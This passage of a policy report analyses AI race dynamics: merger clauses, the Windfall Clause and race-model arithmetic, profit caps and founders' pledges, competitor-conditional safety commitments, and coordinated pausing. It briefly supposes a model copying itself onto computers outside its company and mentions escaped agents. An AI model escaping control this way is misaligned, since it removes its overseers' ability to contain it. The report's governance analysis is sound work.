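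The merger would have put the company with the stronger model under the head of a smaller rival, so it was not an example of a trailing developer giving way to the leader. It is still useful evidence about what a board can deliver. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. A board that promised OpenAI's help to a rival against the staff's wishes might have been able to provide only chips and model weights.

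### Investors, regulators and concentrated power

Investors have far more to lose now. 新智元 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was raising about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Shareholders who had invested at that price because OpenAI might win would fight a decision to stop competing, perhaps in court.

OpenAI's directors would have an unusually good defense if shareholders objected to their invoking the clause. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states obtained. It is debatable whether leaving the race is a safety issue or a business decision, but Not For Private Gain explains that the attorneys general count every decision by the board's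 Safety and Security Committee as a safety issue, so a decision by that committee to invoke the clause would probably qualify. Investors could also receive shares in the surviving project. Google's and Meta's directors have no comparable duty and would have to defend such a decision as good for their shareholders.

Government review could take too long. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and usually wait 30 days. An in-depth investigation can last about a year, which is half of the two-year window. Help without a change of ownership might avoid merger review, but an agreement between competitors to stop competing would still be subject to antitrust law.

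A successful merger might also leave one organisation in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Another of Altman's endgames, the "Demis plan", would merge the main laboratories or channel their research through a single body that supplies new models to participating countries. 新智元 points out that this, like one company's victory, would leave only one maker of the strongest AI. A body that answers to several governments would be less alarming than a private company, but it would still have no rival to notice its mistakes. This is a strong objection to a permanent merger, but a much weaker one to a year or two of help from companies that keep their own boards, staff and weights.

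The clause could make the earlier stages of the race worse. If the first company to come close to AGI gets its rivals' help, every company has another reason to get there first and to exaggerate how close it is. Making help conditional on a strict safety audit would weaken this incentive, because a company that neglected safety to get there first would not receive the help.

### A better-drafted clause

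A redraft should take the verdict away from the companies, allow only one recipient and settle the terms in advance. It might read like this:

> An independent panel names a signatory as host if it finds that the signatory is more likely than not to build AGI within 24 months and has passed the agreed safety audit. If several qualify, the panel chooses the one with the best audit result. Within 30 days, every other signatory stops training models more capable than its current best and lends the host at least 10 percent of its computing power, for safety work only. Each of these signatories receives a fixed share in the host and a vote on whether to deploy the AGI. If the host fails a later audit, it must pause, and the panel may name another host.

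The share and the vote reduce enmity, while the audit gives companies a reason to compete on safety. The 10 percent figure is only an example, but a fixed number is easier to enforce than a promise to assist. The duty could begin only once all the leading developers have signed, so that no company is asked to stop alone.

The panel would need to see each company's most closely guarded work, and no current audit can establish that a system more capable than its examiners is safe. The trigger would also need a better measure than perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman favour for tracking progress towards their proposed limits. Different companies could compare their models by computing it on the same text, but a model's skill at prediction may be a poor guide to whether it can do most human work.

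A developer can fix part of the problem on its own. OpenAI could name the outside panel it would trust to assess a rival, and publish how much computing power it would lend. Anthropic or Google DeepMind would then know what it had to do to qualify, which nobody can work out from OpenAI's 2018 charter.

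## Sharing the profits of advanced AI to weaken the race

Sharing the winner's gains can weaken the race even if every developer keeps competing. The best-known plan is the Windfall Clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked it out in detail.

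### How the Windfall Clause works

A company signs while nobody knows who will win. It owes nothing until its annual profit passes a set share of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Above that point it donates a rising share to an outside body, which spends the money for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Donation from the profit in that bracket |
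|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever reached the third.

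Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit.

The promise costs little while success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing this sum every year from 2060, and they discounted future payments by 10 percent a year. This put the cost of signing at about $649 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Those assumptions hardly fit a frontier developer today. With a 10 percent chance and payments starting in 2035, the cost as of 2026 would be about $189 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become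 less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

### Fair distribution and a weaker race

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to distribute wealth fairly. The donated money could limit inequality and support people who lose their jobs to AI, and it could cross borders more easily than tax revenue, which mostly benefits the country that collects it. Weakening the race is a separate purpose, and whether the donations achieve it depends on what the losing companies think of them.

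Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the winner has to give $40 to a fund, and both companies value each donated dollar at 80 cents, the donation is worth $32 to each of them. The winner ends up with $60 plus $32, or $92, and the loser with $32. The difference between winning and losing falls from $100 to $60, so each company has less reason to risk a disaster to avoid coming second.

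If both companies thought the fund wasted every dollar, the winner would have 60 and the loser nothing. The gap would again be 60, but a good outcome would also be worth less to the winner, so each company would accept the same risk of disaster as before. A fund for the world's poorest people might therefore be very fair but do nothing to weaken the race if the companies' leaders did not care about the fund.

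### The Windfall Clause in a race model

Bova, Müller and Harack tested the second purpose in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They started from the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which enmity, e, measures how much a company minds a rival's victory. They added the pledged share, τ, which is the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. They also added donation enmity, d, which is the fraction of a dollar's value that a company considers lost when the winner donates it instead of keeping it. If companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents, d is 0.2.

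The pledge reduces enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The leader's safety is its lead divided by this reduced enmity, capped at 1. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, with d set at 0.2.

| Pledged share | Enmity after the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Second company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
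| 0% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 45.5% | 0.30 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both companies gain from a large pledge because they give up some money but avoid a 40 percent chance of losing everything. However, the illustrative rates from 2020 would take only about 10 percent of a $5 trillion profit, which would lower the chance of disaster from 40 to 35 percent. A clause would have to take far more to slow a race substantially.

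The paper's main result concerns companies that sign before they know who is ahead. In its standard case, with two companies and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23 percent and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, the danger disappears and each gets 1 − d, the value it places on a donated dollar, so signing is worthwhile if d is no more than about 0.4. Companies gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the expected payoff without a clause falls to 0.33, so they would sign even if they valued a donated dollar at 34 cents.

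This result holds only if every competitor signs, because otherwise the clause does not take effect. It also requires that a disaster hurt all companies equally and that the winner pay what it pledged. Bova, Müller and Harack argue that companies would rarely want to leave once they knew their positions. In the table, even a leader that would like to cut its full pledge to 45.5 percent still prefers the full pledge to no clause.

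That reasoning fails for a leader more than 0.5 ahead, which can already win with complete safety and would get 1 without the clause. It also fails once the race is over, because a company that has built the AI safely no longer has anything to fear from its rivals' haste and gains by keeping the money. The model helps explain why companies might sign, but the agreement would also need a way to make the winner pay, which the model doesn't include.

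### Other ways to share the gains

| Device | What the winner gives up | Who receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A rising share of extreme profits | Good causes | No known signatory among frontier developers |
| Cross-shareholding | A fixed share of its value | The rival | None in both directions |
| Profit cap | All returns above a limit | A nonprofit | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
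| Foundation ownership | A fixed share of its value | A foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| Founders' pledge | Most of the founders' own shares | Causes the founders choose | Anthropic |

Cross-shareholding, in which rivals own part of each other, weakens the race most directly. If two companies each hold 20 percent of the other and the winner is worth 100, the winner's original owners keep 80 and the loser's get 20. The gap between winning and losing is then 60, the same as with a 40 percent donation, because every dollar the winner's owners give up goes to the loser's owners. In the race model's example, swapping about 24 percent of the shares would be enough for complete safety, regardless of how either company valued charity.

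A share swap would not need much cash either. Anthropic and OpenAI are valued at roughly $1.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion, so 20 percent of OpenAI would nearly pay for 20 percent of Anthropic. But companies that profit from each other's sales also have less reason to compete on price, which makes the idea hard to defend under antitrust law.

Existing holdings between AI developers are one-way. Microsoft received 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Google invested in Anthropic while building Gemini, so it loses a little less if Claude wins. Anthropic has no matching stake in Google that would offset its losses if Gemini wins.

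### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's history is the best available test of whether such limits last. When it set up a commercial arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. Like a Windfall Clause, the cap cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap. Fortune (2025) reported Altman as saying that people wanted to use AI far more than the company had expected, and that a conventional structure would be "more understandable". The change took effect that October. The cap had lasted six years, and the nonprofit apparently received no money from it.

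In its place, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion and noted that the Foundation would get more shares if OpenAI's value passed a certain milestone. If OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, the stake may well be worth more to the Foundation than the cap would have been, since the Foundation gains from the first dollar of growth. The stake is worth much less in the extreme future that the cap was meant for. Once all investors had reached their limits, the nonprofit would have received all of each further $100 billion, whereas its present stake would bring it about $26 billion, plus whatever the extra shares added. Removing the cap also means that investors can again gain without limit from winning the race.

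The cap was easy to remove because the nonprofit that stood to receive the profits above it also controlled the company, and no independent charity had a contractual right to the money. Investors can sometimes enforce a company's promises, but they stood to gain from the removal of this one.

The Foundation's grants in 2025 were also small relative to its stake, at about one dollar for every $4,000 it held. It gave about $41 million that year, and its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants should grow, because it has committed $25 billion to health research and to protection against AI's dangers, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports.

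### What companies pledged in 2026

The largest new pledges came with Anthropic's stock market listing in November. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Faisal (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* that these shares were worth roughly $74 billion a few days after the listing. Anthropic also matches employees' donations, by up to three to one according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

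Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued this at $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had estimated about $80 billion at the last private price. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients.

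These sums, though enormous for charity, probably do little to weaken the race. In the race model's example, a 5 percent donation raises the leader's safety from 60 to about 63 percent, and only if its rivals make the same promise. The founders' pledge should matter more, because it covers most of the fortune of the people who decide whether to cut corners on safety. But founders who choose the causes may value the donated money almost as much as their own, which would give them nearly as much reason to want their company to win. Their rivals may not care about those causes at all.

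OpenAI has suggested something closer to a common arrangement. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to an American public fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1 to 5 percent and said that OpenAI had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. In June, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump was interested in public stakes and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half of each company, but that no legal mechanism existed. The companies do not appear to have agreed to the plan. A fund that paid only Americans would also give Chinese developers no reason to slow down.

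### Objections and replies

Directors have to act in their company's interest, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, should judge the promise by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook granted Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but the grant was probably reasonable when the board made it, since the whole company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Directors can defend an expected cost of $649 million as the price of public goodwill and easier recruitment, but they would struggle to defend $189 billion that way. A smaller pledge or a higher threshold would be easier to defend but would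 do less to weaken the race.

A company might also rewrite its promise once it had to pay. American courts often enforce promises to charities, particularly when the charity has relied on them. The 1 percent bracket would help, because a company that had already made small payments could hardly claim that it never meant to be bound. Given what happened to OpenAI's cap, an obvious precaution is to choose a recipient that the company doesn't control. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the recipient's legal fees and give it any AI that would be an advantage in court. They concede that a company rich enough to owe the largest sums might be powerful enough to corrupt the courts anyway.

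A well-drafted clause can prevent the simpler ways of moving profits elsewhere. It can count the profits of all subsidiaries. A company that sells its AI to an outsider would owe a share of the sale price, and it cannot legally pay dividends out of money it already owes. Spending is harder to control, because a developer that puts all its income into chips and data centres can become very powerful while reporting little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using the company's stock market value instead, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. A company might then have to pay in a year when it made a loss, but it could pay in shares, as Anthropic has done with its fund.

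Besides money, developers may race because they want to control the technology or fear what a rival would do with it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from AI but leaves control in private hands. Suppose four-fifths of the enmity in the race model's example concerns control. Even if the companies pledged all the money and valued donations as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster from 40 to 25 percent. To reduce either further, the winner would have to share decisions about how to use the AI.

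## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

A competitor clause is a term in a developer's safety policy that commits it to caution only if its rivals are cautious too. This reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A developer can adopt such a clause without negotiating with anybody, and at least three of the large American developers have done so.

### Three kinds of condition

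We can use the earlier prisoner's dilemma to work out how each kind of commitment affects a rival. In it, each company gets 3 points if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A matching promise has the form "we will slow if you slow". If Anthropic makes one and OpenAI believes it, OpenAI cannot race alone for long, because Anthropic will race too. OpenAI then chooses between 3 points if both slow and 1 if both race, so it should slow down. This only works if Anthropic quickly notices when OpenAI races. If OpenAI can race unseen for a fraction f of the period, it earns 5f + (1 − f) points by racing, which is more than 3 once f passes one half. If both companies make matching promises, each can wait for the other to slow and both can race without breaking their promises, so somebody has to name a starting date.

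An escape clause has the form "we may relax if you do not comply". The company starts out careful but can relax if its rival races, which avoids the 0 points it would get by staying careful alone. Because "may" leaves retaliation uncertain, the clause's effect on the rival depends on how likely the rival thinks retaliation is. If it puts that chance at r, racing is worth 5 − 4r to it, and restraint is better only if r is above one half. A company with a reputation for sticking to its principles therefore deters its rivals less than a ruthless one, because the rivals doubt that it would ever use the clause.

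An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed. Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target. Suppose a contract to slow down takes effect when all five leading developers have signed. A developer risks nothing by signing, because if any other developer refuses, the contract binds nobody and the race continues. If the other four have already signed, the fifth developer's signature replaces a race worth 1 point with restraint worth 3. If four signatures were enough, however, a developer that expected the other four to sign would do better to stay out and race against restrained rivals.

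Every signature therefore has to be necessary, which gives every developer a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this problem, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years later. An assurance contract also removes only the fear of moving first. Once the contract binds, a signatory still gains 2 points by cheating, so the others also need inspections and penalties.

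### The clauses now in force

The most detailed clause about competitors is an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The appendix covers three situations.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
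| Rivals with such models are careful | Strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which one rival is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and only one of the competitors can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not clearly ahead and its rivals are not all careful. A single competitor that is reckless, or too secretive for anyone to tell, is enough to free Anthropic from any commitment to delay. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose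 to pause in any circumstances, and its current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead with a model. If their case rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, must also approve. If Anthropic also finds that the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It may redact sensitive parts but must disclose each redaction.

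OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It first has to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applies the existing framework and links to the 2025 update, so the clause probably remains in force.

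Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a broader and vaguer condition. Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do society little good if only one company applies them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no test for when its adoption would depend on theirs. Meta built a similar condition into its February 2025 framework, under which a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model could therefore fall below the threshold without any change to the model itself.

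These policies are mostly voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each written separate documents to meet such legal requirements, so a company that broke its competitor clause would not necessarily break the law.

### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic's original pledge to pause training, from September 2023, had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

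The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of those industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments. The rewrite also added the appendix on competitors.

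Anthropic in effect replaced an escape clause with something close to a matching promise. It used to have to hold back unless a rival misbehaved, and now has to do so only if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two rules have the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. When the evidence is unclear, the old rule required Anthropic to hold back and the new one does not. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

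Anthropic said it gave up the old promise because, if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious public goals work better.

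Anthropic has also revised its threshold for a highly capable model. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If progress would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that it would not count cases where AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much.

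Small differences in measurement matter at this threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had, and that it was still "evaluating the implications".

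Even so, the duty to delay as a leader probably does not apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and the American companies are too closely matched for that. The duty to match careful rivals would require strong evidence about each of them. Anthropic's six-week training delay therefore looks voluntary. Lotz reported that Anthropic was prepared to extend it.

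### How two escape clauses can lower standards

Safeguards take enough resources to tempt developers to relax them. Constantin put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, so a rival without it could do about a fifth more work with the same chips.

Suppose companies A and B score 80 and 70 on a 100-point scale of safeguards, and each has a clause that lets it relax to 5 points above its rival. If both judge accurately, A drops to 75 and the process stops, because B cannot claim that A's safeguards are weaker than its own. Both companies end up near the lower of the two original scores.

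Companies keep many of their security measures secret, however, so each may underestimate the other. If both underestimate by 10 points, they keep falling.

| Step | Who relaxes | Its estimate of the rival | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 80 | 70 |
| 1 | A | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 | B | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | B | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | A | 40 | 45 | 50 |
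| 6 | B | 35 | 45 | 40 |

At each step, the company that moves believes it is still the more careful of the two. A promise to stay ahead of the rival stops the fall only if the required margin is at least as large as the error, here 10 points. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk would help, but not if the companies apply it to each step separately, because six increases of 2 percentage points might each seem negligible but add up to 12.

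A fixed floor is more reliable. With a floor of 60, both companies stop at 60, whatever they believe about each other. OpenAI's published conditions contain only a floor that moves with its rival's. Anthropic has a fixed floor for at least one danger. Whatever its competitors do, it will maintain its current level of protection against people using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. A fixed floor does put a company at some disadvantage if its rival really is at 20.

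A notice period gives companies time to correct mistakes. If A had to announce its first cut 90 days ahead and publish its reasons, B could show an outside assessor the safeguards that A had missed. A would then move only to 75, and B would have no reason to respond. If B really was careless, it could use the 90 days to improve. If neither happened, the six steps would take at least 18 months, long enough for a government to notice. But if a rival refuses to improve, 90 days of extra caution could use up most of a leader's advantage.

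### Is a conditional promise worth making?

The best defence of these clauses is that a careful company that stops alone leaves less careful ones to lead AI development. It also loses access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and some of its influence over lawmakers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar case for shared limits, arguing that a lab holding back alone can fall behind competitors.

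Whether a careful company does harm by stopping alone depends on how much good it does by staying. Suppose its own models add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while its research and example reduce the risk from each of three rivals by 1 point. If it left, the total risk would rise by 1 point. If it reduced each rival's risk by only half a point, leaving would lower the total risk by half a point. Nobody has measured these effects, and the company making the decision has an obvious incentive to overestimate its own influence. The argument also has little bearing on short delays, because a company that waits six weeks does not give up its place at the frontier.

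Critics reply that a promise that lapses under competition is gone exactly when people need it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The same objection applies to Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead, since waiting is easiest for a company with a long lead. Mowshowitz adds that many people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions. Anyone who took a job there because the company would stop if necessary cannot easily undo that decision.

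The criticism is partly overstated. A leader that delays still gives up revenue and the chance to extend its lead, and the duty to match careful rivals can apply in a close race. Competition may also lead a company to drop an unconditional promise, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic's clause is weakest in the situation its own executives describe, a close race in which nobody can be sure that every rival is careful.

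Recent conduct has been better than the written terms require. When OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks, it added safeguards and does not appear to have used its escape clause. This was after the Hugging Face break-in, when the whole industry was watching. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that AI can be built safely and wrote in November that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it includes no test for deciding that AI can't be built safely, and it relies on Amodei changing his own mind.

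A company could split its promise into an unconditional part and a conditional part. Anthropic has shown that it can delay for six weeks while its rivals carry on. It could promise a six-week delay before every major training run regardless of what rivals do, and a further six weeks if the other leading developers promise the same. Anthropic could keep the unconditional promise without having to judge anyone else's safeguards, and the conditional one would give rivals a reason to join.

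## Proposals to pause or slow down together

Before developers can match each other's delays, they have to agree on what counts as slowing down. In 2026, people used "pause", "pacing" and "speed limit" for measures that would affect a developer's daily work in very different ways. For example, the measures could have different effects on a developer that is halfway through training its next model and whose engineers are using its newest finished model to write research code.

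| Measure | What the developer does on Monday | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the training run and starts no other that would produce a more capable model | Sell and test existing models, and do safety research |
| Slower pace | Continues the run, but waits for an agreed date or an evaluator's approval before the next stage | Prepare the next stage |
| Cap on computing power | Compares its use with its allowance and cancels jobs that would exceed it | Spend the rest of the allowance as it likes |
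| Limit on AI doing AI research | Removes the newest model from the research team's tools | Continue the run with older models and human engineers |

Each measure leaves some ways to make progress. During a pause in training, engineers can still get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools or more time for each answer. Under a cap on computing power, a developer can still find better methods. Suppose effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, normally grows ninefold in a year, with chips and methods each contributing a factor of 3. Freezing the number of chips would cut yearly growth to threefold. But if AI researchers then doubled the rate at which methods improve, to threefold every six months, growth would be ninefold again.

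One answer is to cap the computing power a developer uses for research, because experiments and AI systems that do research both need chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers such caps to rules that block a model until its developer has made it safe enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used.

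### How coordinated pausing would work

Developers also need to know when to stop. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which one model's failure on a danger test leads several developers to pause similar work. Suppose that a new model turns out to be able to copy itself onto computers outside the company. Under the scheme, as described in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), events would run as follows:

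1. Evaluators test the model for dangerous capabilities and discover that it can copy itself.
2. Its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models, withholds them from customers and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put precautions in place, such as tighter limits on which networks a model can reach.
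5. The developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the other developers stop.

- In voluntary pausing, nobody has promised anything, and developers pause only because of public pressure.
- In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to hire an outside evaluator, report failures to one another and pause.
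- With a mutual auditor, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells each of them when to pause.
- With pausing requirements, a law or regulation imposes the duty.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 came closest to a voluntary joint pause, since neither company's failure obliged the other to stop.

A joint pause makes it easier for a developer to admit that its model failed a test. A developer that is three months ahead and pauses alone for three months loses its whole lead, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously or interpret a bad result favorably. If its rivals pause for as long, it keeps the lead. But every developer then pauses more often, because one failure stops them all. If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of failing a test in any quarter, and the failures are independent, at least one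 developer fails in 41 percent of quarters. The real figure would probably be lower, because models at the same level tend to acquire the same abilities at about the same time, so their failures would tend to coincide.

The scheme also needs a workable definition of "similar". A developer that wants to continue will argue that its own model, with different training data and safeguards, is not similar to the one that failed. A retest could settle this by letting each rival resume once an evaluator finds that its model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards. Well-prepared companies might then lose a few days and careless ones several months. That would reward preparation but also pressure evaluators to declare problems solved.

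### Anthropic's June essay and the employees' July statement

The 2026 attempt to organise a joint slowdown began in June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They published internal evidence that Claude was speeding up the company's own research. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 the best model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

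Claude was worse at choosing what to work on. Favaro and Clark asked Claude for the next step at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20 percent of the time. Human judgement was therefore still important in June, but much of the rest of the work was already going faster.

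Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. They thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The parties would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic said that if the means of checking existed and other leading developers verifiably slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This is a prediction about what Anthropic would do, not a promise to match other developers, and nobody has yet built the checking system it depends on.

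*Pacing the Frontier*, the July employees' statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that laboratories should start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

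By the next day the statement had 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at higher rates, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceXAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future".

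Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that the statement was "softpedaling". Soares thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's escaped agents to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want to prepare for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence of how many would accept one now.

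### Amodei's September plan and the replies

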